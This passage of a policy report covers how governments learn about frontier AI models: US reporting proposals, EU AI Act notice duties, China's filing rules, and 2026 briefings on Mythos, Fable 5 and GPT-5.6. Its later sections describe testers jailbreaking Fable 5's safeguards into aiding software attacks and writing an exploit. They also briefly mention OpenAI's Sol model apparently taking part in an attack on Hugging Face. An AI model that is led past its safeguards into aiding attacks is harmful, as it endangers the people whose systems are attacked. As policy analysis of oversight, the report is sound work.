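Complying with a reporting law takes some staff time, which is a small expense for firms with more than $500 million in revenue. The government's expense is more of an obstacle, because it needs staff to read and check the reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a different proposal for federal approval, warns that such an approval process is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep pace with new models. CAISI's budget pays for about 40 people at most, so putting five evaluators in each of five companies would take more than half of its staff.

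Relying on private auditors would reduce the burden. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. But the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier companies to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. Another advantage of government testers is that the government already owns their findings.

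Companies worry about leaks, and a file describing several unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. In response, California exempted the filings from public-records requests. CalMatters noted that even the incident reports that reach legislators may be redacted. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in a coalition letter to Senate leaders that legislators and the public know little about what the models can do (ARI, 2026). Confidentiality does not reduce what the receiving office knows, but it prevents outsiders from noticing when a company has filed only generalities, so the office needs experts who will notice.

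Pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, has been the hardest political problem. A company that must satisfy California, New York and Illinois would rather follow one federal rule, and a single national report would also reach agencies that can interpret it using classified information. According to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that its sweeping pre-emption made it harmful on balance. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

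Pre-emption could leave governments better or worse informed, depending on what replaces the state duties. SB 53 already lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for the state's if it is at least as strict, and companies can then comply with the federal rule instead. That rule need not require companies to report to California, so the state could stop receiving reports that a national agency would then get.

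## Notice to the authorities in the European Union and China

In January 2025, the US federal government lost its legal right to be told about large training runs. The European Union gained such a right in August 2025, and it can in principle learn about a model before training begins. China's main rule applies much later, when a company wants to offer a generative AI service to the public.

### The EU's threshold

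The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure capabilities before a model exists, the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

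Compute is an unreliable test for efficient models. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives 37 billion parameters at work on each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The usual formula puts the main training run at

6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or a third of the EU's threshold, although V3 competed with leading American models of the time. The presumption would not have covered it, and the Commission would have needed evidence of V3's abilities to act.

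The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It delays many of the rules for high-risk AI systems and expands the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It did not change the reporting duties. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to the articles on the threshold, the notice or the duties of companies with systemic-risk models.

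### Why notice can fall due before training

A company must notify the Commission "without delay", and at the latest two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met". The last phrase makes the deadline earlier, because a company should have estimated the size of a training run before starting it. If the estimate is above the threshold, the Commission expects the notice within two weeks. A company with a lower estimate has to keep tracking the total, because later training of the same model adds to it.

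Suppose Northlight, the invented company from earlier examples, settles its plans for Heron on 1 March and starts the eight-week pretraining run on 1 April. It estimates that training will take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so its notice is due by 15 March. The Commission would hear about Heron two weeks before training begins, three and a half months before Northlight's staff start using the model on 1 July, and more than six months before the partners get it on 1 October.

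A company that accepts that its model poses systemic risk can send a very short notice. The Commission asks for the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the company arrived at it, so Northlight could send "1.2 × 10²⁶" and a page of arithmetic. If Northlight wanted to argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite its size, the Commission would also expect achieved or forecast benchmark results, and would strongly advise adding the number of parameters, the training methods and the tools the model will use.

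The early deadline depends partly on the Commission's interpretation. Its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But according to the Act's preamble, companies reserve computing power in advance, so a company would have trouble arguing that it could not have known.

A company would have a better argument that it need not give notice if it did not plan to sell the model in Europe. The duty falls on "providers", which the AI Act defines as those who place a model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the European Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. According to the Commission's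 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an exemption for purely internal processes does not extend to systemic-risk models, but that exemption concerns a model that the company has also built into its own product. It is much less clear whether the Act covers a model that only helps its developer's researchers in California.

### The report under the Code of Practice

The Act requires companies with systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. It leaves the details largely to a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is the simplest way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to explain to the AI Office how it will comply by other means.

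Signatories send the AI Office two main documents through a secure filing system, which they also use for notices and incident reports. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists all of these filings. One of the two main documents is a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company assesses and manages risk across its models. Under the Code, a company must complete this framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, so Northlight would have until 12 April if it sent its notice on the last permitted day.

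The other is the Model Report, which covers one model. It describes the model and its abilities, the risks the company examined, the test results, the safeguards, and the company's reasons for thinking release is acceptable. The company must carry out the assessment before it releases a systemic-risk model in the EU or significantly updates one, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The level of detail depends on the size of the risks, under the principle of proportionality in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

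The Model Report contains much of what an agency would want to know, but it is due only when the company places the model on the EU market. A company that acts in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim version. If Heron's partners are all American, Northlight doesn't have to send the report until the public release on 1 November, seven and a half months after the notice. In the meantime, the Act requires Northlight to keep assessing Heron's risks, but doesn't require it to send each result to the AI Office.

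The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters, even if no one has been hurt, which California's law does not require.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission could not enforce any of this for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require a company to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. It can also demand source code and access to a model, through a network connection or other technical means, and appoint outside experts to test the model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

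If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The AI Office can test a model only after consulting a board of member states, and only if it finds the company's information insufficient or is investigating a systemic risk. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* page describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where the dialogues are not enough. Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's enforcement team started with only 36 people, according to The Next Web's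 *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The European Commission has opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI developers can report violations to the AI Office without going through the companies' managers. An engineer could use it to report that a company had started a large training run without sending a notice.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has received

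The European Commission's list of the Code's signatories includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the relevant one here. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, claiming that the Code restricts innovation. The first list included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed. Meta and the Chinese companies still have to send notices for any systemic-risk models they offer in the EU.

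The Commission has not said how many notices it has received, only that the AI Office has "received information" and held its technical dialogues since August 2025. Several American companies have probably filed notices, since they sell models in Europe that are well above the threshold and most of them signed the Code. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, with allowance for trade secrets. The list would let outsiders check this inference, but it would not show when each notice arrived.

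### Access to Mythos

Anthropic released Mythos Preview before the AI Office could enforce these arrangements. No public evidence shows that any EU body had access to the model before Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026. A week later, Shopifreaks' *European regulators were largely left out of Anthropic's Mythos rollout* (2026) reported a Politico survey of eight European national cyber agencies. Only Germany's agency said it was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, which the British institute had already tested.

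The Commission was talking to Anthropic by 17 April. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the Code obliged the company to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). This broad reading of the duty would help the Commission with models that companies withhold from the EU market.

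Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, told a parliamentary committee on 6 May that her staff had discussed Mythos with Anthropic but did not have access to it. LaCasse (2026), in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, also quotes her as saying the office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities". Without access, that analysis must have relied on Anthropic's publications and what the company said in meetings. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A few days later, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model of its own.

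By then the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not used its power to designate a model as a systemic risk, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Officials planned to travel to San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the company would give Mythos access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission confirmed only "productive meetings" about possible access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026).

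It took ENISA another three months to get the model. Heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that one open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos. The US export controls of 12 June on Anthropic's latest models probably also caused some of the delay, although none of the parties has said so.

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to the AFP story *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* in The New Indian Express (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) notes that this was five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and three months after selected partners received Mythos 5. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU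 cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has described the safeguards on ENISA's version, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agency could measure the model's full abilities.

OpenAI gave ENISA access faster than Anthropic did. According to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026), ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and received GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The announcement doesn't show that ENISA had Astra before the public did.

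ENISA got the model 39 days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, and The Next Web treats this access as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work. But the legal power to demand a model belongs to the Commission, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The threat of enforcement may have helped, since he had said in May that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began. The Commission hasn't said whether its new powers and ENISA's access were connected.

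The AI Office had also been holding regular technical meetings with Anthropic since August 2025, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Anthropic may have mentioned Mythos in those meetings or sent a notice about it, but neither side has published anything that shows whether it did. If so, the EU knew the model existed but still could not test it when banks and ministries began asking what it could do.

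### China's filing system

China's main rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued it with six other bodies in July 2023. The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots, and in practice companies complete the filing before launch.

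The company applies to the cyberspace office of its province. Along with the application form, it submits its own security assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The form also asks about the training data and the computing resources behind the model.

The assessment follows a technical standard that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. A similar national standard replaced it in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the company or a firm it hires draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The standard lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination and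 breaches of privacy. It also urges companies to pay attention to malware and biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for either.

Officials then run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, citing employees at several AI companies, that officials put batches of questions to the models and that one CAC team did this in a company's conference room. One employee said his company failed the first time for unclear reasons and needed months of adjustments. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national regulator for a second review.

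The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025, and the list has grown since. Most of these are not frontier models. Products that only connect to a model already on the list go through a simpler registration.

The duty does not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the Measures exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. The Measures also set no compute threshold and do not require developers to report training runs. A Chinese laboratory could train a model far larger than its published ones and use it for its own research without filing anything under these rules. A company must reassess its service after an important update, but the 2024 standard lets it do the reassessment itself, so officials may not test every new version as thoroughly as the first.

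### What Chinese officials may learn informally

The Chinese state has other ways to learn about its leading laboratories. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so a company would find it hard to refuse if officials asked about a training run. The state also has a formal role in some companies. According to press reports and company records, a fund linked to the CAC took a 1 percent stake in a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance in 2021, with the right to appoint a director.

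Officials have also paid close personal attention to DeepSeek since January 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day the company released its R1 model, and attended another with President Xi Jinping in February. State media reported both meetings. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that the authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, and that those who went had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards.

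The best evidence about an unreleased model comes from the Financial Times. In August 2025 it reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of American ones, and that DeepSeek's attempt to train its next model on them had failed. If so, some officials probably knew about the run while it was under way, because they had an interest in whether the chips worked.

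The claim that the Chinese state routinely knows what its laboratories are training is a further inference, and the claim that it knows what the models can do is a weaker one. Chinese institutions have some of the skills needed to find out. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests that covered cyberattacks and biological risks, but it ran them on models that were already available. It is not publicly known whether any Chinese agency regularly runs such tests on unreleased models.

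### Brussels and Beijing compared

If Northlight were a company selling to Europeans, the Commission would have a compute figure for Heron in March and a detailed account of its risks by November. If it were a Chinese company planning to launch a chatbot at home, the CAC might have no file on Heron until late summer, when it would learn about the training data and try the model. EU law gives officials earlier notice, while Chinese law lets them try the model before the public can. The AI Office could also demand access to test the model, but the Act does not make release conditional on such a test.

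The EU and China also focus on different risks. The EU's reports cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over the model, which also concern American and British testers. The Chinese filing is mostly about what a chatbot tells its users, so a model could pass every Chinese test on political content and still be able to find unknown flaws in an operating system.

China has an advantage over the EU because its leading laboratories, staff and data centres are mostly within its borders, so officials can visit when they have little information on file. Most of the companies the EU wants to hear from are American, and its main leverage over them is access to the European market. That leverage is weakest for a model like Mythos Preview, which its developer did not offer to the European public.

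## Company briefings: what officials knew about Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Since January 2025, no federal law has required American companies to report new models to the government. In 2026, the companies behind several powerful models still chose to tell senior officials about them in meetings and phone calls before the public could use them.

A company can brief officials about a model at any time. Northlight, the invented company from earlier examples, could describe Heron in March, before training begins, or on 30 September, the day before its partners get the model. It could brief the Treasury but not the NSA, and choose what to disclose. Officials don't control the timing or content, but they can question the people who built the model, and a chief executive's warning can reach a cabinet secretary the same day.

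Officials also have to judge whether a company's warning is honest or a sales pitch. This is hard to do from a briefing alone, because a company that calls its own model dangerous is also advertising how capable it is. In April an unnamed administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" over Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, and said the company was using the model to find "friendly ears in the government". The official also said the government has a responsibility to evaluate every model.

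### Mythos Preview: the leak and the briefings

The public learned of Mythos because Anthropic left a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store, along with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported the leak for Fortune on 26 March. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company blamed the leak on human error and confirmed that early-access customers were already trying the model.

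Three days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. The article does not name the officials or say when the warnings began. Anthropic may have briefed officials because of the leak, but it could equally have planned the briefings as part of the model's release, since the leaked draft already described a cautious release that would give defenders a head start.

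Anthropic confirmed the briefings after it announced Mythos on 7 April. A company official told The Hill that it had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's offensive and defensive skills before releasing it externally, according to a copy of the story on the blog Spiegelstuff (2026). Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) cites a company official who named CISA and NIST as two of the agencies briefed. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's founders also confirmed that the administration had heard about the model. These accounts all come from Anthropic, and none gives the date of the first briefing.

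The Treasury's actions are more independent evidence. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the meeting. The timing suggests that Bessent and Powell knew when the announcement was coming, though they could have read about the model in the press after the leak, and many of the bankers were in Washington anyway.

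David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, dates the warning later. He said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Sacks may have meant Amodei's meeting on 17 April with Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, which Axios reported, citing sources briefed on it. His account and the report of warnings in March could both be right if different officials were warned at different times.

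Vice President JD Vance, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in a call on the subject in April, according to a Wall Street Journal story copied on the website SarkariForms.

### How long the model had existed

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February. The earliest dated report of a warning to officials is from 29 March, so officials first heard about the model no more than 33 days after staff got it and at least nine days before the announcement.

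The real gap may have been much shorter than 33 days. Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024 and had seen signs during training that the model would be unusually strong, so someone in the government may have heard about it in February or earlier. Anthropic hasn't published the date it first told any officials.

Training began before staff started using the model, but Anthropic has not said when. If pretraining took eight weeks, as in the earlier worked example, and staff got the model immediately afterwards, training began around the end of December. Officials who first heard about the model on 29 March would then have heard about three months after training began. Any post-training before internal use would make that gap longer.

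Some private companies had early access to the model by 26 March, when many government agencies had not yet heard of it.

### Briefed, but without the model

Officials learn much more about a model from using it than from hearing it described. Before the announcement, Anthropic let outside testers, including unnamed "government organizations", test Mythos Preview for loss of control, manipulation, cyberattack skills and help with weapons of mass destruction. UK AISI was probably one of them. Axios reported that CAISI was also testing the model by late April, but it is unclear whether CAISI had started before 7 April.

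The NSA was also using Mythos Preview by then, although its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Several civilian agencies asked the White House budget office whether they could have access, and the office replied by email that it was looking into it. The Treasury was negotiating for access, even though its secretary had been warning bankers about the model for weeks.

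CISA was in the weakest position of the agencies that Anthropic had briefed. Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 companies and organisations, but two sources told Axios that CISA was not among them. CISA's staff could pass on Anthropic's warning to a water company, but they could not run the model on the company's software to find the flaws an attacker would discover.

Axios could not determine why CISA had no access. The agency had lost more than a third of its workforce during President Trump's second term, and its acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that its resources were "more limited than I would like". These constraints may have made CISA slow to ask for access, or the White House may have preferred to handle the matter itself, since Cairncross was among the officials negotiating access for civilian agencies.

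CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around the second week of June, two months after the announcement, according to two unnamed sources in Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Cairncross's office had still not told the agency how it should use the model. *CISA Deploys Anthropic's Mythos AI to Hunt Vulnerabilities in U.S. Government Code* (Paganini, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that by July a CISA team was running the model on federal code to look for vulnerabilities.

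Anthropic briefed other parts of the government later. It briefed the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. The information officers run the networks that an attacker with a similar model would try to enter.

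A bulletin from California's cyber agency illustrates what information officials outside the briefings had. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), published on 28 April, relied on Anthropic's publications, a Reuters report and material from security firms. It dates the limited release to 14 April, a week after it happened. As a public document, the bulletin could not have quoted confidential filings. But the agency belongs to the same state office that receives companies' summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53, and the mistake suggests that the agency had no detailed file on Mythos to check against.

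As officials learned more, they began to influence who else could use the model. The Wall Street Journal reported around the end of April that the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to more companies because officials thought Anthropic lacked the computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that its talks with the government about adding partners were collaborative, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 partners on 2 June.

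### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a launch that officials expected

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two configurations. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defensive security work.

Officials knew the launch was coming, according to two accounts that favour opposite sides. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had given officials the date several times and that they had not objected. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said that the government had told Anthropic the release would be the first test case for the June executive order. However, the rules for such a test were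 not finished, because the review framework would not be ready for another seven weeks.

The US government also helped to test the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It says that the government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break them in the weeks before launch. The US government's share of that total is unclear. Anthropic's system card for the two models names UK AISI and four private groups among the outside testers of the cyber safeguards, but no US agency. It leaves one other partner anonymous.

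Within a few hours, the British testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. They were still working when Anthropic released the model. Trajectory Labs, a private firm, took five days to adapt an attack to an older Anthropic model with very similar safeguards, and then got that model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

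Anthropic published all of this on launch day and said it expected people to find more jailbreaks. It also reported that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks most dangerous cyber tasks at once. Anyone in government who read the system card on 9 June would have known the safeguards were strong but could sometimes fail.

### Amazon's warning and the June 12 directive

Two days after the launch, Amazon told the administration that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main supplier of cloud computing. Axios reconstructed what followed from unnamed sources on both sides, and Anthropic has given the exact time of the letter:

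- On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials to share a report on the jailbreak. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.
- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official.
- At 1 p.m. the government called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company.
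- At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received the export-control directive.
- By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the two models, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, and it shut off both models for everyone.

Protect Democracy later wrote in a complaint that access was suspended worldwide within 90 minutes of the directive. Axios reported that 90 minutes was the deadline given in the earlier phone call, and that users lost access more than four hours after the letter.

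It is also unclear whether Amazon reported the problem on its own initiative. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, writes that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with officials, but also cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks. If officials did ask, they were using a company as an outside tester after launch, which would make the discovery partly the government's own. Accounts of the other five companies' role also differ. Axios reports that they called officials, and Fox Business reports that they had also found a way round the safeguards.

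### Two accounts of who failed to act

The administration blames Anthropic for refusing to act on a serious warning. Sacks wrote on X that officials reluctantly imposed the controls after Amodei refused the government's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Unnamed officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking for cooperation and that Bessent had told Amodei directly that he was making a bad decision. A senior official speaking to Fox Business accused the company of "recklessness", and another official claimed that Anthropic had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached.

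Anthropic blames the government for demanding a shutdown without explaining why. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the first call was only a request to take the model down in 90 minutes, with no details. The source denied that there had been a retreat, and said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. In its statement that evening, the company said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that the directive contained no specifics.

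Both sides nonetheless accept that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked, that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before the letter arrived, and that the company did not. According to Politico, Amodei argued on the calls that the jailbreak was narrow, so his side does not deny having questioned its importance. The two sides disagree about how much officials explained, whether Anthropic refused to fix the problem as well as to shut the model down, and how dangerous the finding was.

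The published evidence favours Anthropic's view of the danger. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all succeeded.

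Anthropic had a stake in this result, but two outside specialists reached similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models.

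The administration may have had a reason for its hurry that it did not share. Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would explain the hurry if the suspicion was well founded, but Semafor could not establish the basis for it. Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it, which would have left the company little chance to respond.

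The officials have a stronger case about Anthropic's response. Within two and a half weeks, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. An earlier offer to build one might have satisfied the government. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, and few companies would agree to withdraw a product used by millions on 90 minutes' notice without seeing the evidence.

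On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

### Ignorance of the model, or a late finding about its safeguards?

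The record indicates that officials knew before the events of 12 June that Anthropic's new model existed and when the company would release it. They also had a good guide to its abilities, because the NSA had been using Mythos Preview since at least April and the new model was only slightly stronger. Anthropic quotes UK AISI's finding that the two models performed similarly on the institute's cyber tests. In one of Anthropic's own tests, which involved exploiting flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 71 percent.

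Senior officials learned on 11 June that someone had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They seem to have been worried that people the government had not approved could reach the underlying model's abilities through Fable 5. The order in which access returned fits this explanation. The government allowed Mythos 5 back first, for approved users, even though it has fewer safeguards and can be used for more dangerous things. Fable 5 had to wait for the new classifier. If officials had mainly worried about what the underlying model could do, they would have had little reason to release the less protected version first.

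However, an administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. That concern is about the model's abilities, so it would have applied to Fable 5 before anyone broke its safeguards. Officials would then have had a reason to object when Anthropic told them the launch date, but according to the company's source they did not. Either the officials who knew the date did not share the concern, or they trusted the safeguards until Amazon called.

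UK AISI had already found a similar weakness before the launch, and the public system card described it. It is unclear whether the American officials who took Amazon's call knew this. They may also not have known how Fable 5's answers compared with those of models already on sale, which a testing unit could have checked in a few days. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI had stopped publishing reports by then, so this is the company's summary of CAISI's view. If it is accurate, the government's own experts thought better of the original safeguards than the directive suggests.

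Earlier access to the model would not have been enough to prevent the crisis. British testers had early access and found a jailbreak, and Anthropic launched anyway, with the government's knowledge. The officials who could act needed to know before the launch which weaknesses testers had found and how serious they were. Those officials could then have agreed with Anthropic on what sort of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model.

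### GPT-5.6: a preview and a delay

OpenAI was preparing its own launch during the two weeks Anthropic's models were offline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the release with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June, according to O'Brien. Two days later, OpenAI began the limited launch the government had requested.

The company has not said when it previewed the models for officials. The call with Lutnick shows only that officials knew about GPT-5.6 at least two days before the limited release and 15 days before the public one. They had probably known for longer, since the call was part of a series of negotiations between the industry and the administration.

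OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claims that Sol, the flagship version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below the company's threshold for critical cyber risk. If officials heard the same things in the preview, they had reason to think Sol was near the level of Mythos, and they had only OpenAI's word that it was below the critical threshold.

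About 20 customers could use GPT-5.6 at first. OpenAI did not say in its own statement who had chosen them, but it told Fortune that it had proposed names, the government had given feedback, and the first users were customers the government had approved (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Officials therefore knew who was using GPT-5.6 outside the company, which is more than they usually know about a new model.

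Officials used the delay before GPT-5.6's broad release to examine it themselves. CAISI evaluated the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Altman said that Lutnick, Bessent and Cairncross were involved, and described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He did not say what the concerns were. The administration then approved a broad release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release.

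Quartz's account suggests that officials asked for the delay because they had not finished testing the model, and it mentions no specific danger they had already found. If so, they had mostly OpenAI's claims to rely on as of 26 June. By 9 July they had their own results. CAISI has not published those results, so outsiders can't tell whether the evaluation changed anything about the models or only confirmed what OpenAI had said.

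Officials also may not have considered how the model behaved inside OpenAI when they approved it. Sol was one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack, which the company disclosed later in July. It is unclear whether the attack had happened by the time officials cleared the release or, if it had, whether they knew about it.

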